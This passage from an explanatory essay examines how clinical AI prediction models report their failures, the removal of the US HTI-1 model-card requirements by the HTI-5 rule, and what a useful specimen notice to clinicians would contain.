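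Percentage agreement can mislead when assessors call almost everything plausible. Suppose two clinicians each rate 90% of the errors as plausible. They would agree on 82% of cases by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.17. That is poor agreement, but it would look good in a paper that reported only the 85%.

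A plausible error may still be avoidable. Authors who call a failure reasonable should have to show that the event was unforeseeable from the record, not just sudden. PatientTPP, the model for overweight patients, predicted no heart attacks, but its output could still rank patients by their risk of one, so the records did contain a warning.

Clinicians can look for such warnings by reading the histories of patients whose event the model missed. A reader who knows that a patient fell is more likely to notice dizzy spells, so the sample should also include similar patients who did not fall, with the histories in random order and the outcomes hidden. If readers find a warning in 60% of the patients who fell and 55% of the others, the warnings are of little use. If the figures are 60% and 20%, many of the misses were at least partly foreseeable, and the authors cannot attribute them all to chance.

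Even if authors find no difference, the event may have been foreseeable, because a model might detect patterns that clinicians cannot. The authors could then report that they found no warning, rather than that none existed.

### Would longer checklists change anything?

A reasonable objection to adding more items is that the checklists have already grown. TRIPOD had 37 items in 2015 and now has 52 parts, and PROBAST went from 20 questions to 34. *Ethical, legal, and social issues (ELSI) and reporting guidelines of AI research* lists eight guidelines for medical AI published between May 2020 and May 2023. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) also describes checking whether papers comply as time-intensive and hard to scale.

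The record since 2015 gives the objection some support. Nine years after the first TRIPOD checklist, Collins and colleagues were still citing multiple reviews that found key details missing from prediction studies. This suggests that publishing a checklist is not enough and that journals would have to enforce it, though reporting might have been worse without the checklist.

Software may reduce the work of checking papers. The reviewers of the suicide-risk studies used ChatGPT to make preliminary judgements, which they then checked. A program could probably confirm that a paper contains a sentence on how the authors chose their examples, but a person would still have to decide whether the selection rule was fair.

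The new items would also be less work if they applied only to authors who describe their model's errors as plausible or unavoidable. If two clinicians each read 200 histories, half of them from comparison patients, and spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 67 hours in total. That is a real burden for a small team but a modest one for a company that trains models on data from 118 million patients. Counting how many missed diagnoses have an injury code would take far less time and would give readers at least a rough idea of how often accidents were to blame.

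## What clinicians are told about a model at the point of use

A doctor on a ward sees a model's forecast but not the research paper behind it, so the doctor has to learn about the model's limits from the screen, the vendor or the hospital. In the United States, a federal rule has required vendors to supply some of this information since the start of 2025, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

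The rule, known as HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health record software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule's requirements as the closest the United States had come to a model-card mandate for clinical AI. A model card is a short standard document that explains what a model is for, how its makers built and tested it, and where users should not rely on it.

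### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains. HTI-1 therefore reached most of American medicine. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

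Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of the tools it covers, which learn relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The definition is broad enough to include both a simple risk formula and a simulator such as Comet. Vendors that chose to offer such a tool had to make 31 facts about it, called source attributes, available to users. The deadline was 31 December 2024, and the facts had to be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

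Some of the 31 items in the rule, which ONC (2024) published in January, concern matters such as who funded the tool. The table shows the items most relevant to external events.

| What the vendor had to describe | What this could reveal | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients the training data included, and how relevant the data are to the place of use | Whether the model learned from injured patients | No explicit duty to give the dates of the records |
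| Out-of-scope uses, known risks and known limitations | That the tool does not forecast falls, for example | Covers only what the vendor already knows |
| Tests on data from other sources | Whether performance held where patients and care differed | The vendor could mark this as unavailable |
| How, and how often, someone monitors validity over time | Whether anyone would notice a sudden change in care | Describes the process, not the latest result |
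| Validity in local data | Whether the tool works at this hospital | The vendor could mark this as unavailable |
| How often the vendor updates and corrects the model | How long an outdated version might stay in use | The vendor could mark this as unavailable |

A card could therefore leave three of these six rows blank and still comply, as long as it marked them as blank. Like the checklists for research papers, HTI-1 had no item for separate results on repeated and novel diagnoses, or for the number of misses that followed an external event.

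Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes ONC as saying that it had dropped a proposal to make record software show when source attributes for another party's model were unavailable. A hospital running an outside company's model could find no card describing it and no notice that the card was missing.

HTI-1 also required vendors to manage the risks of their own predictive tools, using a method of their choice. They had to analyse threats to validity, reliability, robustness, safety and other qualities, then reduce the risks they found, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. This duty might have done more than the card to address external events, because it required vendors to think about failures in advance. A vendor testing robustness could have checked what happens to its scores when patients stop having routine blood tests, as many did at the Pennsylvania cancer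 clinics.

### What HTI-5 removed

On 29 December 2025 the US health department, of which ONC is part, published the proposed rule HTI-5 (*HHS's Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability (2025)*). It would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. It would also have cut back the decision-support criterion to "fully remove" the model-card requirements (ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

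The whole proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that the cards show whether a tool could produce biased or incorrect conclusions, for example because of the patients in its training data. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay, reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards.

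ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026. It removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still drops the model-card requirements. According to National Law Review, the deletions cover the source attributes, users' access to them, the risk management duty and the vendor's duty to keep all of this up to date.

The decision-support changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The HTI-1 duties remain in the regulations until then, but ONC has issued notices of enforcement discretion for parts of the programme, so it may not enforce every requirement in the text.

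According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC said it removed the duties because clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the medical-device regulator and the federal nondiscrimination rule. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion. That figure is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (108.1/0.07 ≈ 1,544 million). It covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

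Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, and a proposal called HTI-6 could appear before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). It is unclear whether HTI-6 would include new transparency requirements.

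From 28 December, vendors' remaining duties will come from customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and, for some tools, medical-device rules. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the tools inside record systems fall outside device review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum standard for them. That rule offers little protection against failures caused by external events, because a model that missed patients' falls equally often in every group could comply with it.

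### Medical-device rules in the United States and Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers software that counts as a medical device. It recommends labelling that describes the model's data, performance and known limitations, and it includes a sample model card. It also encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after release. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind manufacturers. They must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a gradual fall in the share of cases a model detects might never be reported if nobody connects a missed diagnosis with the software.

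The EU's AI Act has a stricter written requirement. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must cover known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy or endanger health. An epidemic or a supply shortage is arguably foreseeable in this sense, even though nobody can predict when one will happen. But the instructions go to the "deployer", usually the hospital, so a clinician might never see them.

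These duties are not yet in force because a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. So for most of 2027, neither HTI-1 nor the AI Act will require vendors to tell hospitals about such limits, though device rules will still apply to some tools.

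### Incomplete cards and unread cards

Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed about 32,000 voluntary model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. Few of these models are clinical tools. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared the documentation of 12 models from Epic, a hospital software company, with 15 published reporting guidelines and found that it omitted much of the recommended information. Both studies predate the HTI-1 deadline, so they do not show how complete the cards were once the law required them.

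There is less evidence on whether clinicians open the cards. According to National Law Review, ONC relied on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The claim is plausible, but the developers were paying for the cards, and there seems to be no independent published count. ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in its proposal, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But it published the proposal less than a year after the deadline for the cards, which left little time to demonstrate clinical utility.

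The design of the rule may also have kept readership low. Vendors could put the facts behind a link and limit access to a set of identified users rather than all staff, as Hooper Lundy explains. ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians to ask their managers and vendors for the "source attributes". A busy doctor who has to ask for a card, or hunt for it, will probably not read it. Low readership therefore does not show whether doctors would ignore two or three relevant facts placed beside the forecast.

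### A specimen notice

The notice below is for an invented tool that forecasts a patient's next hospital visit. The tool's recall figures in testing are those of Risk Horizons without a language model, and everything else is made up.

> *This is an illustration, not a real product.* This forecast lists ten diagnoses likely at the patient's next hospital visit and gives a range of dates for that visit. Its training records run from January 2016 to December 2023. In testing, it found 65 in 100 diagnoses that the patient had had before and 8 in 100 new ones. The date range was correct for 90 in 100 patients tested, but it may be wrong after an accident, an epidemic or a cancelled service. Testing did not cover injuries, poisonings, new infectious diseases, or periods when clinics closed or tests ran short. The patient's risk of an injury, poisoning or new infectious disease may be high even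 if it is not on the list. The last check at this hospital, on 14 September 2026, used visits from April to June and showed that the forecast found 7 in 100 new diagnoses. The next check is in December 2026. Any clinician can hide the forecast for a patient, and the clinical safety officer, on call at all hours, can switch it off for the whole hospital.

A doctor who knows the training dates can work out which events the model could have learned from, without understanding neural networks. This model's training data cover COVID-19 but not the blood culture shortage of June 2024.

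The notice gives two recall figures so that the reader doesn't assume a model that finds repeat diagnoses can also predict new ones. An average visit in Qu and Färber's data had 16.5 diagnoses. At these rates, the model would find about three of the five diagnoses the patient had before, but only one of the twelve new ones. The notice leaves out AUROC because it can stay the same when every patient's risk doubles.

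The line on what nobody has tested is the most important one for external events because it covers what the list leaves out. The second sentence keeps readers from taking an absence from the list as reassurance. The line also has to be specific to the tool. If the vendor later tests the model on injuries, a recall figure should replace "injuries" on the list.

The date of the last check shows how old the evidence is. If a clinic closed in October 2026, a doctor reading the notice in November would know that no check had covered the closure. The result matters as much as the date, because a model can be checked on time and fail. Here recall on new diagnoses fell from 8 to 7 in 100. If the check covered 2,000 new diagnoses, the standard error would be at least 0.6 percentage points (√(0.08 × 0.92/2,000)), so the drop could easily be chance. A fall to 5 in 100 would be much harder to explain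 by chance.

The line on the date range needs its second sentence because a reader might otherwise assume that the 10% of misses are spread evenly across patients and weeks.

The last line gives someone the authority to act. The Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Nobody knows whether a named officer would have acted sooner, but a nurse who notices a surge at night should not have to find out who is in charge. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it.

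A notice for a risk score might also need a line about missing inputs. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance what a system does when a data source is unavailable. With such a line, doctors using the Pennsylvania cancer model could have learned that patients without a recent blood test nearly always got a low score.

### Why "performance may vary" is not enough

The warning "performance may vary" is always true of every model, so it does not help clinicians tell whether a model is working or failing.

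Suppose a hospital using the invented tool runs short of blood culture bottles. The safety officer would see from the specimen notice that the training data ended before the last such shortage and that nobody had tested the tool during one. That is a reason to bring forward the December check, or to hide forecasts of bloodstream infection until the check is done. The vague warning would give the officer no more reason to act during the shortage than a month earlier.

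Even a specific notice cannot warn that a particular patient will fall. It can only remind the doctor to ask about falls.

### Objections to notices

ONC's main objection, that nobody reads the cards, is probably right about most clinicians during most shifts. But Nonalgorithmic replies, as some commenters did, that the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor AI tools are the real readers. HTI-1 already covered these readers, since Hooper Lundy describes the information as meant for procurement and implementation as well as decisions about individual patients. The number of users who open a card is therefore a poor measure of its value. If only a six-person safety team reads a card in a hospital with 2,000 clinicians, the card has reached 0.3% of them, but that team can switch the tool off for everyone.

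The case for putting a notice in front of every clinician is weaker. Warnings beside ChatGPT's answers improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one trial, but those warnings differed from answer to answer. Clinicians will soon stop noticing a notice that never changes. It might work better to show the full notice when a clinician first uses the tool and again whenever a line changes, and to list only the untested events beside each forecast, though nobody seems to have tested this.

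Another objection, which has some merit, is that a notice shifts responsibility to the clinician. If a patient falls, the vendor can point to the line about injuries, and a longer list of exclusions would protect the vendor better. But doctors were already responsible for asking frail patients about falls, and they can at least see from the notice that the software has not done this for them. "Use with caution" is worse in this respect, because it makes the doctor responsible without identifying what to be careful about. Two lines of the specimen also give duties to other people, who must carry out the December check and answer the safety officer's phone.

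According to Legal 500, commenters on HTI-5 warned that deregulation would shift the burden from vendors to hospitals, which would have to verify tools themselves and might have to buy the old features as premium extras. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these features already and may now be able to see their separate cost. In its analysis, ONC assumes that vendors will invest the savings in innovation rather than lower their prices.

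Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, to require them again with every update, and to record how often staff overrule a tool. As an example of what such records can show, it cites the Texas part of a Medicare pilot, where an AI approved 62% of requests for treatment and the figure rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore reversed about 58% (22/38) of the cases the AI did not approve. A large health system can probably negotiate for this information, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

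Vendors may also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft of HTI-1. Concern about trade secrets is reasonable for a model's code, its weights or a detailed account of its data preparation, but the specimen contains none of these. A competitor could not rebuild a model from its training dates and two recall figures, and Waxler and colleagues published far more than that about Comet.

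The recall on new diagnoses is also commercially sensitive, because 8 in 100 looks bad. A vendor that prints the figure may lose a sale to one that prints "performance may vary", even if the second model is worse, so each vendor has a reason to stay vague while the others do. A rule that applied to every vendor would remove the disadvantage. Until there is one, a hospital can get much of the same effect by requiring every bidder to fill in the same lines.
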